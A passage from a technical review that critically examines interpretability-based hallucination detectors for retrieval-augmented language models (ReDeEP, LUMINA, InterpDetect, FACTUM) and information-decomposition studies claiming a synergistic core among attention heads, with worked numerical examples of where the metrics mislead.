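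The name "parametric knowledge" can also be misleading, because a feed-forward layer works on anything the heads have just copied from a passage, so what it adds may not come only from memory. In the two-passage lighthouse question, a feed-forward layer might help turn "Varga" into "Lisbon" using passage B, and ReDeEP would still count that as parametric knowledge.

In the variant that asks for the country of birth, a feed-forward layer that supplied "Portugal" from memory would raise the knowledge score. The context score might stay low, because neither passage mentions Portugal. ReDeEP could then flag a correct answer because the model had combined its sources.

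Subtracting one score from the other removes information about how large both scores are. Suppose one response has a knowledge score of 0.9 and a context score of 0.8, and another has 0.2 and 0.1, after rescaling both scores to a common range. With equal weights, both responses get a hallucination score of 0.1, so a model that drew heavily on both sources would look the same as one that drew on hardly anything. The difference describes the balance between sources, which is closer to source selection than to integration.

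The settings that worked best are also hard to reconcile with fixed roles for attention heads and feed-forward layers. For Llama3-8B, the token version used three heads and 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers on RAGTruth, but one head and one layer on a second dataset, Dolly. Saying that the problem lies in the later layers means little if 30 of the 32 count as "knowledge" layers.

### LUMINA and the attempt to validate the scores

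In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) criticize ReDeEP for needing a separate choice of heads and layers for each model and dataset. They also argue that its evidence links the scores to hallucination but doesn't show that the scores track the use of passages or memory. LUMINA replaces both scores.

For external context, it runs the model twice on the same response, once with the retrieved documents and once with documents from an unrelated example. At each token, it measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are, using a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. With the similarity function that Yeh and colleagues chose, the formula simplifies to

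Context use = ½ |*μ* − *μ′*|²

Here *μ* is the average of the vocabulary's token vectors, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by the token's probability given the real documents, and *μ′* is the same average given the unrelated ones. If the model moves all its probability from one token to another, the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Such a switch between two city names with a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.4, and one between two unrelated words with a similarity of 0.1 would score 0.9.

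LUMINA improves on ReDeEP because it changes a source and measures the effect on the prediction, while ReDeEP only looks for a resemblance. But LUMINA replaces all the documents at once. On the lighthouse question, it could show that the passages mattered, but not whether the model needed both. It also keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, so once the model has written the first piece of a name, it may predict the rest even without the right documents.

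For internal knowledge, LUMINA measures how late in the network the final prediction takes shape:

Processing rate = Σ *l* × (1 − min(*pₗ*/*p*, 1)) ÷ Σ (*l*/*Hₗ*)

The sums run over every layer *l* except the last. Here *p* is the final probability of the model's top token, *pₗ* is the probability that the logit lens gives that token at layer *l*, and *Hₗ* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the lens's distribution at that layer. The numerator is large when that token still has a low probability in late layers. The denominator shrinks when the intermediate distributions are uncertain, which also raises the rate. LUMINA scales the result down if the token in the response wasn't the model's first choice.

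Late convergence is a questionable sign of memory use. A model that has to find "Varga" before it can find "Lisbon" will probably settle on "Lisbon" late, even if both facts come from the prompt. LUMINA would then count the extra step as reliance on internal knowledge.

Yeh and colleagues tried to validate the measures by working out what should happen if they were sound. They derived four predictions:

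| Measure | Should be higher for | Than for |
|---|---|---|
| Context use | Answers written with documents | Answers written without documents |
| Context use | Summaries | Answers to questions |
| Internal knowledge | Answers written without documents | Answers written with documents |
| Internal knowledge | Descriptions from structured data | Summaries |

All four held in all four models they tested, with *p* below 0.001 each time. They conclude that any score passing every test reflects the corresponding kind of use. This doesn't follow, because although a sound measure should pass the tests, an unsound one may too. For example, a simple measure of uncertainty would probably also rise when the documents are removed.

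The comparisons between tasks are weaker still, since summaries and business descriptions differ in length, format and vocabulary as well as in how much the model needs to draw on memory. With more than 65,000 tokens in the tests, even a small difference can be highly statistically significant. A more convincing test would be to take questions answerable only from the passage and questions answerable only from memory, match them for length and confidence, and check whether the two measures distinguish them.

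As a detector, LUMINA did better than ReDeEP in most comparisons. On RAGTruth, its AUC for Llama2-7B was 0.765 against 0.727, though for Llama3-8B it was slightly behind, at 0.745 against 0.750. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, its lead for Llama2-7B was much larger, at 0.915 against 0.677. However, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, averaged over the length of the response, reached 0.910 on the same data. LUMINA was clearly ahead of that baseline for Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B.

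GPT-5 classified 100 of LUMINA's mistakes, 50 false alarms and 50 missed hallucinations. It attributed 36 of them to wrong labels or poor documents, which doesn't quite support Yeh and colleagues' claim that these two causes explain most of the mistakes. The largest single group was 32 missed hallucinations in summaries, where most of the text came from the documents and kept the overall score low. Yeh and colleagues also note that the remaining errors tended to occur in tasks that needed more reasoning, where integration would matter most.

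### Reading one model's activations to judge another

LUMINA worked about as well when the scores came from a different model than the one that wrote the response. Scores from Llama2-7B detected hallucinations in Llama3-8B's responses at least as well as Llama3-8B's own scores did.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed ReDeEP's chunk-level scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about company financial reports. The model has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each, so every sentence gets 448 context scores, one per head, and 28 knowledge scores, one per layer. They dropped redundant scores and trained a hallucination classifier on the remaining 341. The training labels came from another hallucination detector, with two language models as additional judges.

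The broad pattern from Llama2-7B reappeared in Qwen3-0.6B, where every head had a higher context score on truthful responses and the later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated ones. But Tan and colleagues found no correlation with copying heads, so they gave the classifier scores from all the heads. The detector stays largely intact, but part of the original explanation for it does not hold for this model.

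The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.747 on Qwen3-0.6B's own responses. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated responses that are flagged. On GPT-4.1 mini's responses, the classifier's F1 was 0.754, close to the 0.769 that GPT-5 achieved by reading the text. The classifier flagged many of these responses, which gave it a recall of 0.94 but a precision of 0.63.

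This result is useful for anyone who wants a detector that needs little compute, but it weakens the case that the scores show how a model used its sources. Qwen3-0.6B's activations can only reflect how Qwen3-0.6B processes a finished response next to its documents, including whether the two texts fit together, and not what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini. Tan and colleagues defend applying the scores across models by assuming that any model should rely more on context for a well-grounded response. If so, the scores describe the relation between the response and its documents, which might also explain why they work on a model's own responses.

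### When stronger feed-forward activity is a good sign

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that seems to contradict ReDeEP. They studied reports in which a model cites one of up to 15 documents after each sentence, and tried to detect citations that don't support the sentence. They measured only at one token, the digit that identifies the cited document.

FACTUM has four scores. The first is a context score much like ReDeEP's, except that it averages all the passage tokens, weighted by the attention they receive. The second is the share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the prompt, where models often put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The third is the length of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and the fourth is the cosine similarity between that vector and the one that attention adds in the same layer.

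Dassen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in both models, feed-forward layers added longer vectors at correct citations than at false ones. They suggest that the model is using its memory to corroborate what it has read. If so, the model is using the two sources together, and ReDeEP's formula would penalise it for doing so.

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because ReDeEP measures the change in predicted probabilities across a whole response, while FACTUM measures the length of a vector at one digit. A layer can add a long vector that hardly alters the prediction, as the 0.99 example suggests. The length of an update, like the change in probabilities, doesn't show where the update came from, so "corroboration by memory" remains a guess.

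Of these methods, the fourth score comes closest to measuring an interaction between attention heads and feed-forward layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, their updates were more aligned at correct citations. In the larger model, alignment at correct citations was lower in the features selected for the best classifier, but higher in those selected for the other two. Dassen and colleagues see a shift with scale, from pathways that agree to pathways that contribute different things. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and scale was not the only difference between them, because the analysis kept all the components in the smaller model but only the top quarter in the larger one.

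More importantly, updates can be aligned without joint dependence. In the Colosseum example, the updates that raise Italy's score could be well aligned even though their effects just add together.

FACTUM's best AUC was 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger one. ReDeEP's two scores, used with the same three types of classifier, had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.67. For the larger model, they did worse than perplexity, which had an AUC of 0.670. Dassen and colleagues attribute this to the unreliability of the logit lens, which is plausible. They also object that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, but its published formula ranks only the passage tokens.

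### What happens on other tasks and datasets

The strongest evidence against reading these scores as signs of source use comes from a very simple rule. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, broke down ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth by task. Its AUC was below the pooled figure on every single task:

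| Model | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

This can happen because the pooled AUC also compares responses from different tasks. Business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than responses to the other tasks. A detector that recognises business descriptions will therefore rank many pairs from different tasks correctly, even if it can't tell a true description from a false one.

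To see how far this alone would go, Dubanowska and colleagues labelled every business description as hallucinated and everything else as truthful. The AUC for Llama2-7B was 0.712. Their figures make it possible to reconstruct why. The test set has 226 hallucinated responses, of which 123 are business descriptions, and 224 truthful ones, of which only 27 are. The rule flags 54.4% of the hallucinated responses and 12.1% of the truthful ones, and for a yes-or-no rule

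AUC = ½ (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712.

ReDeEP's scores of 0.733 and 0.746 are barely higher than the rule's, and its correlations with the human labels, 0.398 and 0.420, are lower than the rule's 0.449. The task is also easy to identify from activations. The business data comes in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names, and a linear probe on Llama2-7B's last layer identified these prompts perfectly.

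ReDeEP may detect more than the format, since its AUC of 0.636 on questions is somewhat better than chance. But for Llama2-7B's business descriptions, it ranked truthful responses as more suspicious than hallucinated ones, which a general measure of misplaced reliance on memory shouldn't do. LUMINA's pooled AUC of 0.765 on RAGTruth also needs to be broken down by task before anyone can interpret it, and Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately. The task rule cannot explain LUMINA's results on HalluRAG, because every example there is a question.

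Dubanowska and colleagues then tested ReDeEP with settings tuned on a different dataset. For Llama3-8B, its AUC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly, but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the AUC fell only from 0.754 to 0.723 when the settings were tuned on Dolly instead, perhaps because the difference between tasks helps under almost any settings.

They also took Llama2-7B detectors they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. ReDeEP's AUC was 0.516. A linear probe on the raw activations did better than ReDeEP on RAGTruth, with an AUC of 0.795, but scored only 0.514 on SQuAD, so the failure isn't specific to ReDeEP's formulas. A language model produced the SQuAD labels by comparing each answer with a reference, whereas human annotators labelled RAGTruth. This change in what counts as a hallucination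 could explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to chance.

A newer benchmark tests ReDeEP on much longer documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) introduced TRIVIA+ in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. Its source texts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for the questions in RAGTruth. It has 3,224 responses by three models. Annotators judged each sentence against the source text, and about 35% of the responses contained something unfaithful.

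ReDeEP's F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+ with Llama2-7B, and from 0.612 to 0.531 with Llama2-13B. A detector that flagged every response in TRIVIA+ would have an F1 of 0.517 (precision 0.348, recall 1). ReDeEP therefore seems to do only slightly better than flagging everything, although the comparison is rough because the method couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses.

Chen and colleagues see those failures as a structural limit of attention-based detectors. But Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the choice of model may have contributed as much as the method. The Llama 2 models also didn't write the TRIVIA+ responses they were used to score, and InterpDetect likewise scores text with a model that didn't write it.

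Chen and colleagues' choice of examples could also have affected the results. To find more hallucinations, they favoured questions where a model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, meaning it shared few words with the reference answer. They acknowledge that this may leave out subtle errors that keep most of the correct wording. But when they grouped the responses by ROUGE score, the detectors' AUCs differed by no more than 0.05 between groups, so this selection probably didn't distort the comparison much.

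The benchmark is also difficult for other methods. The highest AUC among the detectors in the main comparison was 0.795, from a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the document and the response and gave a verdict, had an AUC of 0.766 and the highest F1, 0.694. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several judgements for each sentence.

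## Synergy between attention heads over time

ReDeEP and its successors compare attention heads with feed-forward layers. Other researchers compare the heads with each other and look for synergy. Synergy seems much closer to integration, since the two lighthouse passages supply the answer only together. But a synergy score also depends on the rule researchers choose for separating synergy from redundancy, and on what they choose as the target that the heads' information is supposed to be about.

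### Splitting information into four parts

Partial information decomposition needs two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a target, Y. (Most papers call the inputs "sources", but here they are usually attention heads, not passages or images.) The information that the inputs carry about the target falls into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn
I(X₁; Y) = Red + Unq₁
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Unq₂

Red is redundant information, which either input supplies on its own. Unq₁ and Unq₂ are each unique to one input, and Syn is synergy. Researchers can estimate the quantities on the left, but that leaves three equations for four unknowns, so they need a further rule. A common choice is minimum mutual information, or the minimum rule for short:

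Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Synergy is then the information the pair provides beyond what the more informative input provides alone. Here are the rule's results for three small cases in which every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two independent bits differ (exclusive-or) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
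| A bit that both inputs copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A list of two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exclusive-or is like the lighthouse question, and the two copies are like two passages that state the same fact. The minimum rule gives sensible results for both, but not for the list. If passage A names a lighthouse's designer, passage B names its keeper, and the model only has to repeat both names, it combines nothing. Yet the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, because it compares amounts of information, not whether the content is the same. Each input supplies one bit, so one bit counts as shared, even though X₁ reveals nothing about X₂. The parts must add up to two bits, so the remaining bit counts as synergy.

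*Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the information theory library dit, describes a stricter requirement called the identity axiom. Under this axiom, if the target is just a list of the inputs, redundancy should equal the mutual information between the inputs. For independent bits, redundancy is therefore zero, so each input provides one bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

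In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the minimum rule can find redundancy between uncorrelated inputs. They separate "source redundancy", which comes from correlation between the inputs, from "mechanistic redundancy", which comes from the way the inputs map onto the target. This distinction labels the extra redundancy but does not remove the extra synergy. They also note that the minimum rule gives an upper bound on redundancy. In the equations above, each additional bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so the rule also gives an upper bound on synergy.

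The choice of rule matters even for a simple system. If the target is 1 only when both input bits are 1, the pair supplies 0.81 bits of information about the target and each input alone supplies 0.31, so the minimum rule gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits for the same example using a different definition, which counts only what an observer could learn about the target from a signal that reveals nothing about either input separately.

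### Signals that change over time

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended the method to signals that change over time. The target is now the pair's own next state, and the quantity to split up is

I(X₁(*t*), X₂(*t*); X₁(*t*+1), X₂(*t*+1)).

At each step, information can be redundant, unique to the first signal, unique to the second, or synergistic. Pairing the four categories at step *t* with the four at step *t*+1 gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, information that is in only one signal at step *t* and in both at step *t*+1 has been copied. Information that stays synergistic is persistent synergy, and information that stays redundant is persistent redundancy.

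Both quantities describe how well two signals predict their own future, and neither involves the model's answer. A pair could predict its future very well even when the model wrongly answers "Oslo".

### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this method to language models. They followed brain research that found synergy dominates in regions linked to complex thought and redundancy dominates in regions that handle sensation and movement.

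The researchers gave the models 60 short prompts in six categories, ranging from grammar correction ("He go to school every day") to writing a dialogue. Each model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, the researchers recorded the L2 norm of each attention head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

They calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged each over time and over the prompts. They then scored each head on both measures by averaging the values of all the pairs it belongs to, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

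In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. The researchers call the middle layers the "synergistic core". They found the same pattern among the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. These experts are specialised feed-forward networks, and the model sends each token through a few of the many it has. Because the results are ranks, rescaled from 0 to 1 within each model, they show where synergy is relatively high but not how much there is, since some heads would rank highest even in a network with hardly any synergy.

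Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training to find out whether the transformer architecture alone produces this pattern. The pattern was absent from the earliest versions and emerged gradually during training. This is good evidence that it depends on learning, but it doesn't show what the model learned, because training changes much about a head's output besides how it works with other heads.

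The researchers also treated the pairwise scores as links in a network. The synergy links connected heads across the whole network by short routes, a property called global efficiency, while the redundancy links formed separate clusters. Both findings match what earlier work reported for the human brain.

### What two unrelated signals score

A version over time of the list of independent bits is a pair of independent bits that each keep their value from one step to the next. Neither bit affects the other, and nothing combines them.

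For signals over time, the minimum rule applies to every combination of a starting point and an end point. The table shows the results in bits. "Each signal" means information available from either signal alone, so each of its entries is the smallest value across both signals.

| At step *t* ↓ / at step *t*+1 → | Each signal | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
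| Signal 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top-left entry is the persistent redundancy, 0 bits. The bottom-right entry is the total information, 2 bits, which still includes everything that the simpler combinations account for. To isolate persistent synergy, start within each row and calculate "both together" minus "signal 1" minus "signal 2" plus "each signal". From top to bottom, this gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. Doing the same with these four results gives

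1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits.

So two unrelated signals get 2 bits of persistent synergy, which is as much as all the information in the system. The other parts sum to zero because four of them equal −1 bit.

| Pair of bits | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each keeps its value | 2 | 0 |
| Identical, both keep their value | 0 | 1 |
| Both change at random, but whether they differ stays the same | 1 | 0 |
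| Both change at random | 0 | 0 |

Only the pair with 1 bit of synergy has a joint property that persists even though neither bit does. That pair scores half as much as the pair that never interacts.

These formulas match the published documentation. Imperial MIND Lab's manual page for the function that performs the decomposition, *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists the minimum rule as the default. BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.AtomsPhiID* documents a separate implementation and defines persistent redundancy as the minimum of the four signal-to-signal values, which here are 1, 0, 0 and 1. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the synergistic-core study that used the published software, gives the general rule and the subtraction in an appendix.

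Head norms vary continuously, and by default the software treats signals as normally distributed. The problem remains. If a signal's correlation with its own previous value is *r*, its current value supplies

*c* = −½ log₂(1 − *r*²)

bits about its next value. For two independent signals, the same calculation gives a persistent synergy of 2 × min(*c₁*, *c₂*), or twice the contribution of the less persistent signal. If *r* is 0.5 for both, the result is 0.42 bits, and if *r* is 0.9, it is 2.40 bits. A head whose norm changes slowly will therefore score high with every other slow head.

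Correlation between the heads lowers the score less than one might expect. Two heads could be correlated because both respond to punctuation, for instance, even if each norm otherwise depends only on its own past. With *r* at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5 between the heads, synergy is 2.23 bits and redundancy is 0.16 bits. With a correlation of 0.9, synergy is still 1.63 bits and redundancy is 0.77 bits.

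The heads that rank as most synergistic may therefore be those whose norms change slowly and have little in common with other heads' norms. Middle layers could well contain more of these heads, if they respond to the topic of a text while early and late layers respond to individual words. Training would also produce such differences, so this explanation fits the Pythia result. It might even account for the network findings, since correlated heads naturally form clusters but links that depend on each head's own persistence need not. This remains a conjecture because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how persistent the norms were in each layer, but anyone with the recordings could check it quickly.

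The measure has a reasonable defence. If two bits keep their values, whether they differ also stays the same, and neither bit alone predicts whether they differ. In this sense, the pair holds joint information that persists. Riedl and Rosas call a related pairwise score "emergence capacity" because it concerns a system's ability to have a joint property, whether or not anything uses that property.

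Two attention heads can have a high synergy score even if the model never integrates the information they carry. Suppose the norm of one head indicates who designed the Marrick lighthouse and the norm of another indicates who was born in Lisbon. Together, the two heads determine the answer to a question that requires both facts. They would get a high synergy score even if no later component combined the facts and the model guessed.

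A simple test is to pair one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from an unrelated response. Each series keeps its own persistence, but the two series cannot reflect any interaction between the heads. If the synergy score stays as high as before, interaction between the heads did not produce it. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the score would rise from 1.63 to 2.40 bits.

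### Which redundancy rule the study used

The methods section of the synergistic-core paper gives the redundancy formula of Williams and Beer, who introduced partial information decomposition in 2010, instead of the minimum rule. Their formula takes the minimum separately for each possible value of the target and then averages the results, so its redundancy is never higher than the minimum rule's and is sometimes lower.

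The other evidence suggests that the study used the minimum rule. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the published code, whose documentation lists the minimum rule as the default. Riedl and Rosas also state that the study used this rule, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. The notation may have caused the confusion, since Zhang and colleagues write the minimum rule as I_min, the same symbol that the synergistic-core paper uses for Williams and Beer's formula.

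The two rules agree for the list of independent bits. Each input supplies one bit about the target, whatever the target's value, so Williams and Beer's formula also gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Switching between these rules wouldn't fix the problem, although a rule that satisfies the identity axiom would fix it in this example.

### Norms, pairs and prompts

Even with a perfect decomposition, the norm of a head's output gives only its length and discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0) all have a norm of 5. A head that copies "Varga" and one that copies "Reke" might write vectors of equal length in different directions. Swapping the designers in passage A would then reverse the right answer but leave the norms unchanged.

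The norm can also change for reasons unrelated to content. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens averages many vectors, which partly cancel out and produce a shorter vector. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the norm before the step that writes the head's output to the residual stream. That step can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a long vector may not have a large effect. The researchers call the norm a simplification that works for broad patterns but misses much of what a head encodes.

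A model might also join the two lighthouse facts at a single token, just before it writes "Lisbon". Persistent synergy measures what carries over from each token to the next, averaged over 100 tokens, so that one step would barely affect it. Within a single forward pass, the model combines information across layers, which this analysis doesn't treat as steps in time.

Measuring only pairs can miss synergy among larger groups. For example, if a target depends on whether the sum of three bits is odd, any two of the bits give no information about it, but all three together give one bit. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the study measures only how common pairwise synergy is. A full decomposition becomes intractable at about six variables, and a language model has hundreds of heads or more.

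The choice of prompts is the biggest limitation for studying how the model combines sources. All 60 are short, self-contained requests, such as why people wear sunglasses or how many apples remain after giving some away. A few require combining two numbers, but none supplies separate passages, and the researchers didn't compare questions that need one source with matched questions that need two. Averaging over all the prompts would also hide any difference between them. An obvious test would compare the two-passage lighthouse question with the version where passage A already gives Varga's birthplace, keeping prompts and answers the same length. If synergy measures integration, it should be higher when the model needs both passages.

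Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also note that they did not analyse ordinary feed-forward layers, and that they used their own prompts instead of standard benchmarks, which would have made comparison with other work easier. Leaving out feed-forward layers matters for questions that combine a passage with memory.

### Disabling and retraining the heads

The study's interventions provide its best evidence that the ranking identifies important heads. In one experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off more and more heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Both versions received the same text at every step, so early differences could not build up. In all four models, switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than switching off heads in random order.

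They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Disturbing the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, and disturbing redundant heads reduced it the least.

Both results would also follow if the "synergistic" heads carried different information. Removing a head does little harm if another head carries the same information, but it hurts performance if no other head does, whether or not the model combines that information with anything else. Ablation can therefore show whether a head has a backup, but it can't distinguish unique information from synergy.

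Layer position is another possible explanation. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from throughout the network, so the comparison partly measures the effect of damaging the middle layers. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would remove this difference.

Some earlier studies found that models can lose middle layers with little harm, which seems to conflict with the idea of a vital core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that need little integration. That is possible, but when they measured next-token probabilities on prompts like grammar corrections, the synergistic heads still mattered more than random ones. Results on MATH alone cannot settle the issue either, because it has no matched set of problems that need less integration.

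In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They used both reinforcement learning, in which the model generated solutions and received rewards, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce worked solutions. They ran each version five times.

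| Comparison on MATH | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic against random heads | Hedges' *g* about 1.4 | No significant difference |
| Synergistic against redundant heads | Hedges' *g* about 5.0 | No significant difference |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples, so it doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. If runs of the same kind typically differed by 0.3 percentage points, a *g* of 5.0 would mean a gain of 1.5 points. With five runs per group, a rough 95% interval for *g* in the comparison with random heads is about 0 to 2.8. The evidence for an advantage over redundant heads is much stronger.

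Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to generalise, which needs synergy, whereas supervised fine-tuning encourages it to memorise, which any head can do. But the two experiments differed in training data as well as training method. As with the ablations, the results could also mean that the middle layers are a good place to train, regardless of their synergy.

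### A follow-up on reasoning

Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to mathematical reasoning. They recorded head norms while models answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. They called persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation", and subtracted one score from the other without converting them to ranks.

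In Qwen3-8B-Base, composition was highest in the middle layers. The other four models were less uniform. The peak came earlier in Qwen3-4B, heads of both kinds alternated across the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, and the pattern in Gemma3-12B was broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as support because the strongest composition was never in the outermost layers. Most layers are not among the first or last few, so this condition is easy to meet.

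They standardised every series so that heads with large outputs would not dominate. This removes differences in scale but not in persistence, and the signals in the calculation above would score the same after standardising.

The study also includes feed-forward layers, which the original work left out. When Zhang and colleagues used only the feed-forward outputs of Qwen3-8B-Base, composition rose gradually with depth. When they added the attention outputs, the peak in the middle became sharper. They conclude that the exact profile depends on which parts of a layer they include.

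A separate experiment is more informative about combination because it concerns content. The models read short word patterns, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the rule with one vocabulary and tested it with another that had no words in common. The probe did best in the middle layers, where the identity of the last word also became harder to read.

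A network has to compare words at different positions to represent such a rule, so this is evidence of a joint computation. However, the six rules form three pairs that differ only in the fourth word, so a probe could reach 50% accuracy from the three words of the unfinished example alone, compared with one in six by chance. The experiment also used a single source and did not compute a synergy score. It relates to the head norms only in that both effects appear at similar depths.

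Zhang and colleagues then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, leaving the first and last layers intact. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they started with the heads with the highest composition scores, and slowest when they started with those with the highest preservation scores. This reproduces the earlier ablation result on another task, but the same two explanations apply. Heads without a backup should matter more, and the layers were not matched. The researchers say their interventions show functional importance but don't reveal the algorithm. They also note that analyzing pairs of heads may miss interactions within larger groups.

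### Redundancy in groups of three

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) went beyond pairs of heads and found every triple redundant, with no synergy. The models were BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama, and for BERT and GPT-2 the analysis covered only the first layer. This doesn't contradict the finding of a synergistic core, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that redundancy dominates in early layers.

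For each of 500 examples from GSM8K, Bouchaffra reduced each head's activity to the positions that received the most attention, then calculated how much information the heads shared. For three heads, he used a quantity that is negative when redundancy outweighs synergy.

The 500 examples seem to have been too few to measure how much information the heads share. In BERT, nearly every pair of heads shared about 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 examples can produce. A pair reaches this value when each head has a different attention pattern for every example. One head's pattern then identifies the example, and therefore the other head's pattern, so the two heads appear to share everything even if they do unrelated jobs.

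The result for triples follows automatically. If three heads each have 500 different patterns, the formula gives −6.215, which looks like strong redundancy. If one of them has fewer patterns and an entropy of *h*, it gives −*h*. In GPT-2, pairs of heads shared between 5.4 and 6.2 nats of information, and Bouchaffra links the variation to head 1, whose attention was more predictable. The triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 scored −5.403, as one would expect if the score were just the negative of head 1's entropy.

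Bouchaffra also used the scores to decide which heads to remove. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised its perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while random removal raised it to about 38.0. His method keeps the heads that have varied attention patterns and share the most information with others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that redundant heads matter least. However, the shared information was so close to its maximum that the variety of each head's patterns may have mostly determined which heads were kept.

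### The case for information decomposition

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers should use information decomposition whenever they claim that a system is more than the sum of its parts. People use words such as "synergy" and "emergence" loosely when describing attention heads, groups of AI agents, and teams of people and AI. Riedl and Rosas propose that, in all these cases, behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

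This standard is useful, but the synergistic-core study doesn't clearly meet it. Riedl and Rosas present the study as a leading example and write that the core is causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration. But its researchers measured synergy about the heads' future norms, not about a task outcome, and they did not vary how much integration the tasks demanded.

Their own guidelines address many of the problems with the existing measurements. They ask researchers to:

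- compare time series with shuffled versions, and rule out persistence within each signal as an explanation
- repeat the analysis with a second redundancy rule that could disagree with the first
- check that the software gives the right answer for known cases, including UNQ, the usual name for a target that lists two independent bits
- avoid treating observed synergy as evidence of cause, or of a joint mechanism.

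The synergistic-core paper reports neither a shuffled comparison nor a second redundancy rule. Riedl and Rosas point out that it found the same pattern in attention heads and in experts. That makes the pattern less likely to be an artifact of one architecture, but the minimum rule used to measure redundancy could affect both results in the same way.

They also describe a test that avoids the minimum rule. It uses a summary of the whole system, V, and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

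Ψ = I(V(*t*); V(*t*+1)) − Σ I(Xₖ(*t*); V(*t*+1))

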